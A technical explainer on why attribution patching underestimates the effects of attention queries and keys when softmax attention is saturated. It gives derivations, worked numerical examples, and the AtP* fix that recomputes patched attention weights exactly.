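# Saturated attention as a cause of missed components in attribution patching

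## What attribution patching estimates and where attention enters

Attribution patching is a mechanistic interpretability method for estimating which internal parts of a language model cause a particular output. Changing a part and rerunning the model is a dependable but slow way to test whether that part matters. Attribution patching instead uses gradients (the slopes also used in training) to estimate a score for every part from a few passes through the model.

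The scores are approximate, and one error involves attention, which moves information between tokens (words or pieces of words) in a model. When an attention head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, the method can give a score near zero to the components that make it attend to that token. *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) described this error and proposed a fix, which recomputes the attention weights exactly before using any gradient.

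### One attention head

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, keeps a vector for each token position and updates it layer by layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector, the residual stream, as a channel that each layer takes its input from and adds its output to. Attention layers move information between positions, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately through many neurons. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel and add their contributions independently, so describing one head is enough to explain how the others work.

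Let $h_i$ be the residual stream at position $i$ as the head receives it, after a normalisation step. The head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q h_i, \qquad k_i = W_K h_i, \qquad v_i = W_V h_i$$

Queries and keys settle where information comes from; values are the information. For each position $j$ up to and including $i$, the head computes an attention score, the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$, scaled by the square root of their length $d_k$:

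$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1 for each query:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{s_{il}}}$$

With two tokens and scores of 1 and 0, the weights come to 0.73 and 0.27. Raise the first score to 2 and they become 0.88 and 0.12. The head's output at position $i$ is the weighted average of the values,

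$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j,$$

and a fourth matrix, $W_O$, maps $z_i$ back into the residual stream.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced this design in *Attention Is All You Need*. They added the divisor $\sqrt{d_k}$ because they suspected that large dot products push the softmax into regions where its gradient is extremely small, which would hinder training. A trained head can still produce widely separated scores despite the divisor, and the small gradients are then a problem for anyone who uses them to measure importance.

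The formulas also show why queries and keys are more susceptible to this than values. With the weights fixed, $z_i$ is linear in the values, so it changes in exact proportion to the change in $v_j$. A query or key affects the output only through the softmax. Replacing $q_i$ changes all of that query's weights, while replacing $k_j$ changes one score for every query from position $j$ onward, and the softmax then redistributes each of those queries' weights.

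### Activation patching and the true effect

Activation patching measures what a node contributes by swapping its value and rerunning the model. A node is one internal activation treated as a unit. Kramár and colleagues use two sets of nodes. The first contains every attention head's query, key, value and output vectors at each token position, with each vector as a separate node. The second contains every MLP neuron at each token position.

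The experiment needs two prompts. The behaviour of interest occurs on the clean prompt, and the noise prompt supplies replacement activations. In one of their pairs the clean prompt names Barcelona as a city and breaks off after "Country:", where the right continuation is Spain. The noise prompt has Beijing instead, and the right continuation is China. A metric reduces the model's output to a single number, here the negative log probability of "Spain". The researcher runs the noise prompt and saves its activations, then runs the clean prompt with one node overwritten by its saved value, lets the later layers recompute, and sees how far the metric has moved:

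$$I(n) = \mathcal{L}\big(x^{\text{clean}} \mid n \leftarrow n(x^{\text{noise}})\big) - \mathcal{L}(x^{\text{clean}})$$

Here $n(x)$ is the node's activation on prompt $x$, $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the metric after an ordinary run, and the arrow marks the overwriting. A positive $I(n)$ means the swap made "Spain" less likely. Attribution patching is meant to approximate $I(n)$, the node's true effect.

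The "true" effect measured by activation patching is relative to the chosen prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching finds the components that deal with the difference between the two prompts. Changing Barcelona to Beijing exposes components that carry the city's identity or retrieve its country. A component that signals that a country name comes next has nearly the same activation on both prompts, so patching it has little effect even if the model depends on it heavily.

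The direction of the swap also matters. Putting noise-prompt values into the clean run, as above, is called noising, and it tests whether a node is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising puts clean values into the noise run and tests whether a node is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that the two methods can find different nodes. Suppose component C works only if A and B both carry the right information. Noising either one breaks the behaviour, so a noising sweep finds both. Denoising A alone doesn't restore the behaviour, because B still has the wrong value. If C can instead work from either A or B, denoising finds both and noising finds neither.

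Real models contain circuits of the either/or kind. Some have backup heads, which take over part of the work when an earlier head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss. Noising the main head then understates the head's normal contribution. This is a limit of activation patching itself, so a perfect estimate of the true effect would have the same limit. In a false negative of attribution patching, by contrast, the true effect is large but the estimate ranks the node as unimportant.

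### Why nobody measures every node

Measuring each true effect takes one forward pass, a run of the model from input to output. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a 70-billion-parameter language model. The count matches the architecture in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which has 80 layers with 4 × 8,192 = 32,768 neurons each, multiplied by the prompt's 1,024 positions. Measuring every node's effect for one pair of prompts would put about 2.7 trillion tokens through the model, nearly twice the 1.4 trillion in its training run.

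There are fewer attention nodes. Chinchilla has 64 heads per layer, which makes about 5.2 million query nodes on the same prompt and as many key nodes. Finding which queries and keys matter would still take over ten million forward passes, and each additional prompt pair would require more.

### The first-order estimate

Attribution patching treats the swap as a move between two points. Keep the clean prompt fixed and let $f(u)$ be the metric when node $n$ has the value $u$. The true effect is then $f$ at the noise activation minus $f$ at the clean one. With $\delta = n(x^{\text{noise}}) - n(x^{\text{clean}})$ for the change in the activation, a Taylor expansion around the clean activation gives

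$$I(n) = \delta^{\mathsf T} \nabla f + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\mathsf T} H \delta + \dots$$

where $\nabla f$ is the gradient and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives, both taken at the clean activation. Attribution patching keeps the first term and drops the rest:

$$\hat{I}(n) = \big(n(x^{\text{noise}}) - n(x^{\text{clean}})\big)^{\mathsf T} \left.\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x^{\text{clean}})}{\partial n}\right|_{n = n(x^{\text{clean}})}$$

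For a single neuron, attribution patching multiplies the change in activation by the slope of the metric at the clean activation. If the activation is 0.5 on the clean prompt and 2.0 on the noise prompt, and the slope at 0.5 is 0.2, the estimate is 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. The estimate is exact if the slope stays at 0.2 from 0.5 to 2.0.

In general, the estimate need not be close to the true effect. The error consists of the dropped terms, which *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) splits into the quadratic term above and a remainder that grows at most with the cube of the size of $\delta$. Both shrink quickly as $\delta$ gets smaller, but $\delta$ is set by the two prompts, and the researcher cannot reduce it without asking a different question. The score also uses only the gradient at the clean activation. When that gradient is close to zero, the score is small regardless of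 how much the activation matters (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026). Saturated attention has this effect on the gradients of queries and keys.

### Two forward passes and one backward pass

Attribution patching is fast because it uses backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training. Backpropagation starts at the metric and applies the chain rule one operation at a time back towards the input, so it computes the gradients at later activations before it reaches earlier ones. Attribution patching keeps these intermediate gradients, which training discards after using them to update the model's parameters.

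Attribution patching therefore requires two forward passes, one on the clean prompt and one on the noise prompt, to obtain the activations, and one backward pass from the metric on the clean prompt. Each node's estimate then takes only a subtraction and a dot product. One backward pass is enough for all the nodes because every gradient is computed on the same unpatched clean run. Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for each swap because each swap creates a different run.

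Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, which introduced the method under this name, estimates how much compute it saves. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the whole procedure takes the equivalent of about four forward passes. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads by Nanda's count, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes, which makes attribution patching about 30,000 times faster.

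Nanda's formula estimates the effect of denoising instead. It puts clean values into the corrupted run (Nanda's name for the run on the noise prompt) and takes the gradient there. Nanda notes that the method works equally well in either direction, and the same procedure does apply to both. The numbers can still differ, because the gradient is taken at a different point and the formula estimates a different effect. Kramár and colleagues chose noising, and "true effect" and "estimate" in the definitions above always refer to noising. They also tried denoising on one task, where their improved method looked notably worse, and had no satisfactory explanation.

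Because the estimate is linear, a head's score over a whole prompt is the sum of its scores at each position. Many analyses report only that sum, in which a positive score at one position can cancel a negative one at another. Scores can also cancel across prompts, so Kramár and colleagues average the absolute values of the estimates over prompt pairs.

The estimates match the measured effects much better in some cases than in others. In Nanda's tests on GPT-2 Small, which used sentences where the model has to work out who received an object, the estimates were good for head outputs, queries, keys and values. They were bad for the whole residual stream and for the first MLP layer, where a swap changes much more at once. Nanda still expected trouble in circuits that depend on a few attention weights very close to zero or one, so a good match for queries and keys on one task is weak evidence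 about other tasks. In the most discouraging result, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between estimated and measured effects (r = 0.089) in π0.5, a model that turns images and instructions into robot actions. For one type of altered instruction, the estimate had the wrong sign.

### Ranking, verification and what stays hidden

Researchers usually compute the estimates for all nodes, rank the nodes by absolute value, and check the top ones with activation patching, a step that Kramár and colleagues call verification. For example, *The Point of No Return* (2026), a study of the sentence at which a model's written reasoning commits to a deception, ranks attention heads by attribution patching and then patches activations across the whole sentence. Verifying the largest estimates is also hard to beat when the number of exact measurements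 is fixed. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) use it as the main baseline for their method in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* and call it a strong one.

Verification catches false positives much more easily than false negatives. A false positive, an unimportant node with a large estimate, ranks near the top of the list, where one forward pass exposes it. A false negative ranks so low that nobody measures it. Kramár and colleagues account for this in their metric, which counts the forward passes a researcher would need, working down the ranking, to find the nodes with the largest true effects. Each false positive adds only one pass to that count, while an important node at rank 500,000 takes half a million passes to reach. Nanda had already set the same priority when introducing the method, arguing that for a tool that narrows a search, false negatives matter "way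 more" than false positives or errors in the size of an effect.

In practice the researcher stops long before rank 500,000. Someone who verifies the top 1,000 attention nodes of Chinchilla 70B on a 1,024-token prompt has measured about one node in 21,000, and may see nothing wrong in any of the measurements. The ranking doesn't show whether an important node was missed. A statistical test can bound the effects of missed nodes, but it requires further runs of the model. A missing query or key node is easy to overlook because the same head's value and output nodes can pass verification. The resulting account of the behaviour then correctly identifies the head and the information it moves, but omits what made the head attend to the token that information came from.

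## Why the estimate collapses when attention is saturated

Backpropagation reaches the queries and keys through the softmax, so it multiplies the gradient by the softmax's derivative. When one attention weight is close to 1, that derivative is close to zero. Kramár and colleagues list this as one of two common causes of false negatives in attribution patching. The other is cancellation between effects of opposite sign. A short derivation explains the first cause and also shows when a near-zero gradient is harmless.

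### The gradient on one attention score

Take a single query and drop its index, so that token $j$ has score $s_j$ and weight $a_j$. All the weights share one denominator, so changing one score changes every weight:

$$\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial s_j} = \begin{cases} a_j(1 - a_j) & \text{if } k = j \\ -a_j a_k & \text{if } k \neq j \end{cases}$$

Raising a token's score increases its weight and reduces the other tokens' weights by the same total. For two tokens with weights of 0.73 and 0.27, the derivative of the first weight with respect to its score is 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.20. If that score rises by 1, the linear estimate of the new weight is about 0.93, while the exact softmax value is 0.88. This error is too small to make anyone miss a component.

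The metric depends on the weights through the head's output $z$. Let $g_k$ be the gradient of the metric with respect to the weight on token $k$. Because $z$ is the weighted average of the values, $g_k$ is the dot product of $v_k$ with the gradient at $z$. It is the rate at which the metric changes as token $k$'s value enters the output with more weight. The chain rule then gives the gradient with respect to one score:

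$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_j} = \sum_k g_k \frac{\partial a_k}{\partial s_j} = a_j\,(g_j - \bar g), \qquad \bar g = \sum_k a_k g_k$$

So the gradient on a score is the token's weight times the difference between its $g_j$ and the weighted average over all tokens. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which develops another way of scoring components, gives the same expression in terms of values, as the weight times the difference between the token's value and the average value, projected onto the output direction of interest.

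Either factor can make the gradient small. Suppose the metric is the negative log probability of the right answer, and a head attends to two tokens. The first is useful, with $g_1 = -2$, and the second is neutral, with $g_2 = 0$. With equal weights, the average is −1 and the gradient on the first score is 0.5 × (−2 + 1) = −0.5. Now let the first token have a weight of 0.999. The average is then −1.998, almost the same as $g_1$, so the gradient on the first score is 0.999 × (−0.002), or about −0.002. The second token differs from the average by 1.998, but its weight is only 0.001, so the gradient on its score is about 0.002. Both gradients are about 250 times smaller in magnitude than with equal weights, although the first token is as useful as before and the head now relies on it almost completely.

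From here it is one step to the estimate for a query. The gradient of a score with respect to the query is the key divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$, so the first-order estimate for a query whose replacement changes the scores by $\Delta s_j$ is

$$\hat I(q) = \sum_j a_j\,(g_j - \bar g)\,\Delta s_j$$

This is the covariance between the score changes and the $g_j$ across tokens, with the attention weights as probabilities. When one token holds nearly all the weight, there is little spread under these probabilities, so the covariance is close to zero even if the score changes are large.

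Sridhar and Johansen (2026), in *Echo*, show that if $m$ is the largest weight, the softmax can multiply a small change in the scores by at most $2(1 - m)$. The limit for any set of weights is 1/2, so at $m$ = 0.999 it falls to 0.002, again by a factor of 250. They derived this to argue for replacing attention layers with a different mechanism, because small gradients also hamper training. The limit treats keys and values as fixed and holds for any number of tokens, so a long prompt does not raise it.

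### One patched key

Suppose the patch replaces a single key. For any given query, only one score changes. Write $Z$ for the sum of the exponentials of all the other scores, which stay where they were. The weight $p$ on the patched token is then

$$p = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + Z} = \sigma(s - \log Z), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

As Kramár and colleagues point out, the softmax here is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and flattens at both ends. Its slope is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p$ = 0.5 and 0.000999 at $p$ = 0.999.

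Attribution patching computes the change in the score exactly, because the score is a dot product and therefore linear in the key. The error comes from multiplying that change by the slope of the attention weight at the clean score. Suppose the clean weight is 0.999 and the noise key lowers the score by 10. The clean score is log(0.999/0.001) = 6.9 above $\log Z$, so the patched score is 3.1 below it, and the weight falls to 0.043. The true change in the weight is −0.956. The slope is 0.000999, so the linear estimate is −10 × 0.000999 = −0.010, about 96 times too small.

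The same factor applies to the metric if the rest of the model responds linearly. When only one key changes, the attention weights on the other tokens stay in the same proportion to one another, so the head's output is $p$ times the patched token's value vector plus $1-p$ times the average value vector of the others. Both vectors are fixed, so the change in the metric is a constant times the change in $p$. In the two-token example, where that constant is −2, the patch raises the negative log probability by 1.91, while attribution patching estimates an increase of 0.02.

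The estimate's error depends on the head's clean attention weight. The table shows the same patch, which lowers an attention score by 10, applied at different clean weights.

| Clean weight | Patched weight | True change | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00005 | −0.500 | −2.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.0004 | −0.900 | −0.900 |
| 0.99 | 0.004 | −0.986 | −0.099 |
| 0.999 | 0.043 | −0.956 | −0.010 |
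| 0.9999 | 0.312 | −0.688 | −0.001 |

At an attention weight of 0.5, the estimate is five times too large. At 0.9 it is right, but only by coincidence for this patch. After that, each additional 9 in the weight divides the estimate by ten, while the true change stays large. Weights of 0.9 and 0.999 look similarly concentrated on an attention plot, but the estimate misses almost the entire effect at 0.999.

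The size of the patch matters just as much. If the noise key lowers the score by 1 instead of 10, a weight of 0.999 falls only to 0.997, and the estimate is off by less than a factor of two. The error is serious when the clean weight is extreme and the patch is big enough to shift the head's attention elsewhere.

Including the next term of the Taylor expansion barely helps. At a clean weight of 0.999 the sigmoid also has almost no curvature, so for a drop of 10 in the score the quadratic term adds −0.050 and brings the estimate to −0.060. Adding more terms does not solve the problem, because the sigmoid's Taylor series around this score converges only for changes smaller than about 7.6.

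### Flips and overestimates

A query patch changes all the scores at once. With two tokens, the mathematics is the same, because each attention weight is still a sigmoid of the gap between the two scores.

Consider a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone, and suppose that a head at the last position puts 0.999 of its weight on "Mary". In the noise prompt Mary gives the drink, and the query from that prompt puts 0.999 on "John" instead. Patching the query takes the weight on "Mary" from 0.999 to 0.001, a change of −0.998. The gap between the scores has moved by 13.8, so the linear estimate is −13.8 × 0.000999 = −0.014. (The numbers are invented, and Nanda's estimates on sentences of this kind were good.)

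A complete flip is a particularly bad case because both endpoints lie on flat parts of the curve. In the earlier example, using the slope at the patched end, where the weight is 0.043, would have given −0.42, which is at least the right order of magnitude. For the flip, the slope at the noise end is also 0.000999, so using it still gives −0.014.

If the softmax is flat only at the patched end, the linear estimate is too large instead of too small. For example, raising the score by 6.9 from a starting weight of 0.5 brings the weight to 0.999, a change of 0.50, while the linear estimate of the change is 0.25 × 6.9 = 1.73. That would put the weight at 2.23, but an attention weight cannot exceed 1. An overestimate like this produces at worst a false positive, which verification catches.

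### A token that starts with almost no weight

A patch can also draw attention to a token that received almost none on the clean prompt. The sigmoid is as flat near 0 as it is near 1, so attribution patching misses this effect too.

For a token with a small weight $\alpha$, raising the score by $\delta$ gives a new weight of

$$\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} + \delta\right)$$

When the attention score rises by $\delta$, the weight grows by a factor of about $e^\delta$ while it remains small, but the linear estimate grows by a factor of only $1 + \delta$. If the weight starts at $\alpha$ = 0.001, a rise of 3 increases it to 0.020, while the estimate is 0.004. A rise of 6.9 increases the weight to one half, while the estimate is 0.008, and a rise of 10 increases it to 0.957, while the estimate is 0.011.

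A token with initial attention weight $\alpha$ gains substantial attention only once its score has risen by about $\log(1/\alpha)$. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that if the rise falls short of this threshold by $t$, the new weight is at most roughly $\sigma(-t)$, and if the rise exceeds it by $t$, the new weight is at least $\sigma(t)$. For $t = 2$ these bounds are 0.12 and 0.88, so the token goes from marginal to dominant within about four units of score. The threshold grows only logarithmically as the initial weight shrinks, from 4.6 for a weight of 0.01 to 6.9 for 0.001 and 13.8 for one in a million.

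Tanyel and Ayvaz use the threshold to answer a different question, namely how replacing only a learned part of a model's internal state can attract attention to a position where an ordinary patch of the whole state would not. They patch the residual stream, which passes through normalisation before it becomes a key, so their result holds only while the change is small relative to the state. A patch on the key itself comes after normalisation, so the score change is exact and the threshold applies to patches of any size as long as the other scores stay fixed.

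This widens the set of keys that attribution patching can miss. It can miss the key of the token that the head attends to on the clean prompt, but a key at a position with an attention weight of 0.001 may also have a large true effect, if its noise-prompt version would draw most of the head's attention. Such a key looks unimportant because its estimate is small and an attention plot of the clean run shows almost no attention there.

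### Why queries and keys are hit hardest

Saturation doesn't spoil the scores of a head's values or output, because both come after the softmax. The gradient on a value is the attention weight times the gradient at the head's output, summed over the queries that attend to it, so it is largest when the weight is 1. Earlier components that write to the residual stream, such as MLP neurons, do affect the head's softmax, but they usually have other paths to the metric and lose only part of their score.

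Saturation can affect the estimate for a query more than the estimate for a key. A query feeds one softmax, so its whole estimate collapses if that softmax is saturated. A key takes part in a separate softmax for every query from its own position onward, and its estimate is a sum over all of them. Each saturated softmax removes only its own term from the sum, so when several queries depend on a key and only some of their softmaxes are saturated, the key keeps part of its score. In many tasks, though, only the query at the last position matters, and if its softmax is saturated, the key's estimate collapses too.

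As this account predicts, many of the false negatives in Kramár and colleagues' rank plots for the language model Pythia-12B are queries and keys whose replacement changes an attention weight considerably.

Zhang and Wang instead trace most of the error in attribution patching to nonlinearities in the network downstream of the patched component, and argue that curvature at the component itself explains little. Across three model families, the metric's curvature with respect to an activation was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates for MLP neurons with the curvature of each neuron's own activation function raised the error above 750%.

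Zhang and Wang's finding can be reconciled with saturation, because the softmax is downstream of the query and is the first thing the query's scores pass through. Local curvature is also a poor guide to the error when the softmax is saturated. At a weight of 0.999, the curve is almost straight, but the estimate is still wrong by a factor of 96. The finding does rule out the claim that saturation is the main source of error for every kind of node. Most neurons have no softmax immediately after them, and their estimates go wrong for other reasons.

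### When saturation does no harm

When one key is patched and the rest of the model responds linearly, the true effect is the change in that token's weight times the difference between its $g_j$ and the average for the other tokens. If either factor is zero, the true effect is zero, and a score near zero is correct.

The first factor is zero when the patch doesn't change the head's attention. For example, in the pair of prompts that name Barcelona and Beijing as cities, a head may attend to city names, and the key at that position may match the query equally well on both prompts. The head's attention then stays the same however saturated it is. The patch changes the value at that position instead, and attribution patching estimates the effect of that change well.

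Very strong saturation can even reduce the risk of missing an important head. If the head's top weight is within a millionth of 1, the score has to fall by almost 14 before the weight drops to one half, and a fall of 10 lowers the weight by only about 0.02. The estimate is still far too small relative to the true effect, but the true effect is also small. The risk is greatest at intermediate saturation, where the slope is nearly flat but an ordinary patch can still change the head's attention substantially.

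Tanyel and Ayvaz measured how much of a patch's effect depends on changes in attention weights. In six models of 124 million to 1 billion parameters, they copied the whole residual-stream state from one prompt into another at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region. When they repeated the copies with all later attention weights frozen at their unpatched values, 0.90 of the summed effect remained. Changes in where heads attend therefore accounted for only about a tenth of the total in those tasks. This is a reason not to assume that every saturated head has a hidden effect, but it is weak evidence about any particular analysis. A sum over thousands of sites can hide a few where attention is decisive, and a pair of prompts chosen to redirect a head would give a different figure.

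The second factor is zero when the tokens' values affect the metric in the same way. If a name occurs twice and both occurrences carry the same information, moving the head's weight from one to the other changes nothing downstream. Then $g_j$ equals the average and the gradient vanishes at any weight, saturated or not. (Redundant values can also produce a misleading gradient near zero, which is a separate problem.)

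A researcher can't distinguish these harmless cases from a false negative using the gradient alone, because the score is close to zero in all of them. The cases differ in how far the attention weights would move under the actual patch and in how different the values are.

### How concentrated attention is in practice

The derivative that weakens the gradients also helps to explain why training tends to produce extreme attention weights. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, study a simplified attention head whose scores and values train together. Each score moves according to how much its token's usefulness differs from the weighted average. A token that is slightly better than average gains weight, which makes its value train faster and increases its lead. For a classification loss, they prove that all the weight ends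 up on one token, even though many solutions spread the weight more evenly. For regression, the effect is only partial. Real training stops long before this limit, and real heads have constraints that the simplified head leaves out. But Varre and colleagues also compared two matched 7-billion-parameter language models, one with softmax attention and one with unnormalised sigmoid attention, and found that the softmax model's heads put a clearly larger share of their weight on their top token.

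Several recent studies have measured how concentrated attention is in trained language models. These measurements show how common the conditions for the error are, but not how many components are missed, which would require comparing estimates with true effects.

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, come closest to measuring the quantity of interest. They counted how often a single token received more than 0.95 of a query's attention weight, on text the model had memorised from its training data and on text it had not. In Pythia-2.8B this happened about 22,400 times per head on the memorised text and 16,000 times on the unmemorised text, a ratio of 1.40. In GPT-2 XL the ratio was 1.76. Someone tracing how a model recites a memorised passage should therefore expect more saturated attention than they would find on ordinary text.

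A cutoff of 0.95 is mild, though. At that weight, the linear estimate for a score lowered by 10 is half the true change. The counts combine rows like this with rows at 0.9999, where the estimate misses nearly all of the change, without giving the number of each.

Much of the concentration is on the first token of the prompt. The weights have to sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to read must still put its weight somewhere. In most models it goes to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites a measurement by Qiu and colleagues on a 15-billion-parameter model, in which 46.7% of all attention went to the first token, and 83% in one layer. These figures suggest saturation but don't establish it, because they are averages, and an average of 83% is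 possible without any single weight above 0.95.

*Contribution Weights* (2026) shows how much the sink affects such statistics. It measures concentration with entropy, which is zero when one token has all the weight and rises as the weight spreads. For LLaMA-8B, the mean entropy was 1.21 with the first token included and 2.61 without it. If these figures use natural logarithms, they correspond to even splits over about 3 and 14 tokens. Heads that look sharply focused may therefore spread their remaining attention widely.

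*From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) calls an attention head "rigid" if its entropy always stays below a tiny value such as 10⁻⁵, and contrasts these heads with ones whose entropy changes from query to query. An entropy that low means that the top attention weight is within a millionth of 1. The gradient on a rigid head's scores is therefore practically zero on every prompt, but the scores also have to change by about 14 to shift its attention to another token.

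Architecture also matters, so figures measured on older models like Pythia or GPT-2 may not carry over to newer ones. In a comparison that Rizwan and colleagues cite, adding a gate that lets a head output nothing cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. The gate did not have this effect in their own experiments, on models of about a million parameters. In Kimi K3, a recent model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 69 of the 93 layers use linear attention, which has no softmax to saturate, and the other 24 use gated softmax attention.

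Most saturated heads that attend mainly to the first token are probably idle, and for those heads a low score for queries and keys is no loss. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026), a census of all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B over 102,400 queries, treats weight on sinks as abstention and counts it separately from the reading of content. A third of the heads account for half of that reading. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence: removing the heads with the strongest focus on the first token consistently had minimal impact.

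However, removing a head is a different experiment from patching its query. Removal shows what the head contributes while it attends to the first token. It doesn't measure how much it would matter if a noise-prompt query made the head attend to another token and write that token's value into the residual stream. Varre and colleagues cite earlier work in which heads attended to a sink for some kinds of text and were active on others. If such a head is idle on the clean prompt and active on the noise prompt, patching its query can have a large true effect that the gradient at the clean prompt almost entirely misses.

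## Recomputing attention for patched queries and keys

Attribution patching can avoid approximating the softmax by its slope, because the scores under a patched query or key are dot products of vectors that the two forward passes have already produced, and taking the softmax of those scores takes little compute. Kramár and colleagues' query-key fix computes the patched attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for the steps after the weights.

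### What to save from each run

The fix uses the same two forward passes and one backward pass as before, but it needs different quantities from them. From the noise run, the researcher saves every head's queries and keys. From the clean run, they save the queries, keys, attention scores and attention weights. The backward pass supplies the gradient of the metric with respect to each attention weight,

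$$g_{ij} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x^{\text{clean}})}{\partial a_{ij}},$$

for the query at position $i$ and the token at position $j$. For query and key nodes, the gradient calculation ends there. The backward pass still has to continue through the softmax, because components in earlier layers need their own gradients, and the fix leaves those gradients as they were.

Each noise vector replaces the clean vector at the same position, so the positions of the two prompts have to correspond. The *transformer_lens.patching* documentation for TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, recommends prompts with the same number of tokens.

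### A patched query

To patch the query at position $i$, combine its noise value with the clean keys and apply the softmax:

$$a'_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_{j \le i}\left(\frac{q_i^{\text{noise}} \cdot k_j^{\text{clean}}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

The estimate is the change in each weight times the gradient on that weight, added up over tokens:

$$\hat I_{\text{fix}}(q_i) = \sum_{j \le i} (a'_{ij} - a_{ij})\, g_{ij}$$

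Each query has its own softmax, so patching one query doesn't change the attention weights of the other queries in that head. Multiplying all the noise queries by all the clean keys and applying the softmax therefore gives the patched weights for every query node in the head. This takes about as much compute as the head's attention in an ordinary forward pass.

### A patched key

Replacing the key at position $t$ changes one score for every query from $t$ onward. Let $a^{(t)}_{ij}$ be the weights after that replacement. The estimate adds up the changes over all the queries that can see the key:

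$$\hat I_{\text{fix}}(k_t) = \sum_{i \ge t} \sum_{j \le i} \big(a^{(t)}_{ij} - a_{ij}\big)\, g_{ij}$$

Each key needs its own recomputation of the attention weights, whereas all the queries can share one. Putting all the noise keys into the head at once would give the weights for a joint patch of every key, not for a patch of each key alone. On a prompt of $T$ tokens, each recomputation produces up to $T$ weights for each of up to $T$ queries, so the direct method takes on the order of $T^3$ operations to cover all $T$ keys. For a 1,024-token prompt, that is about a billion weights per head, compared with about a million in the head's ordinary attention matrix.

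Kramár and colleagues avoid this with a shortcut, which appears in their appendix as Algorithm 4. Take a single query and drop its index again. Since the weights on the other tokens keep their proportions when one key changes, a move from $a_t$ to $a'_t$ on token $t$ multiplies every other weight by the same factor, $(1 - a'_t)/(1 - a_t)$. The change in the whole vector of weights is then

$$\mathbf a' - \mathbf a = \lambda_t\,(\mathbf e_t - \mathbf a), \qquad \lambda_t = \frac{a'_t - a_t}{1 - a_t},$$

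where $\mathbf e_t$ is the one-hot vector, with 1 at position $t$ and 0 elsewhere. Its dot product with the gradients gives this query's contribution to the key's estimate:

$$(\mathbf a' - \mathbf a) \cdot \mathbf g = \lambda_t\,(g_t - \bar g), \qquad \bar g = \sum_j a_j g_j$$

(Kramár and colleagues write $s_t$ for $\lambda_t$ and $b$ for $\bar g$.) The average $\bar g$ is the same for all keys, so it needs computing only once per query. The sigmoid then gives the patched weight $a'_t$ without re-evaluating the other exponentials. Each query-key pair therefore takes a fixed number of operations, and the total for a head is on the order of $T^2$.

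For the same query and key, ordinary attribution patching gives $a_t \Delta s_t\,(g_t - \bar g)$, where $\Delta s_t$ is the change in the score. The fix keeps the factor $g_t - \bar g$ but replaces $a_t \Delta s_t$ with $\lambda_t$. These two quantities have the same sign and are nearly equal when $\Delta s_t$ is small, so for a single query the fix can change the size of a key's contribution but not its sign. The fix can still change the sign of the sum over several queries, or of the estimate for a patched query, where all the scores change at once.

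### Three tokens by hand

Suppose a query can attend to three tokens, with clean attention scores of 8, 1 and 0. The gradients of the metric with respect to the three attention weights are 2, −1 and 0. In one experiment, patching in the noise query changes the scores to 0, 6 and 0. In another, the query is unchanged, and patching in the noise version of the first key lowers the first score to 0.

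| Token | Gradient on weight | Clean score | Clean weight | Score, query patched | Weight, query patched | Score, first key patched | Weight, first key patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 0.99875 | 0 | 0.00247 | 0 | 0.212 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0.00091 | 6 | 0.99507 | 1 | 0.576 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.00034 | 0 | 0.00247 | 0 | 0.212 |

The query patch moves almost all the attention from the first token to the second. With the fix, the estimate is

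$$2 \times (0.00247 - 0.99875) - 1 \times (0.99507 - 0.00091) = -2.99.$$

Without the fix, the estimate depends on the gradients with respect to the scores. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) writes each of these gradients as a sum over pairs of tokens, where each term is the product of the two weights and the difference between their gradients. This gives 0.99875 × 0.00091 × 3 + 0.99875 × 0.00034 × 2 = 0.0034 for the first score and −0.0027 for the second. With score changes of −8 and 5, the linear estimate is −0.027 − 0.014 = −0.041, which is 73 times too small.

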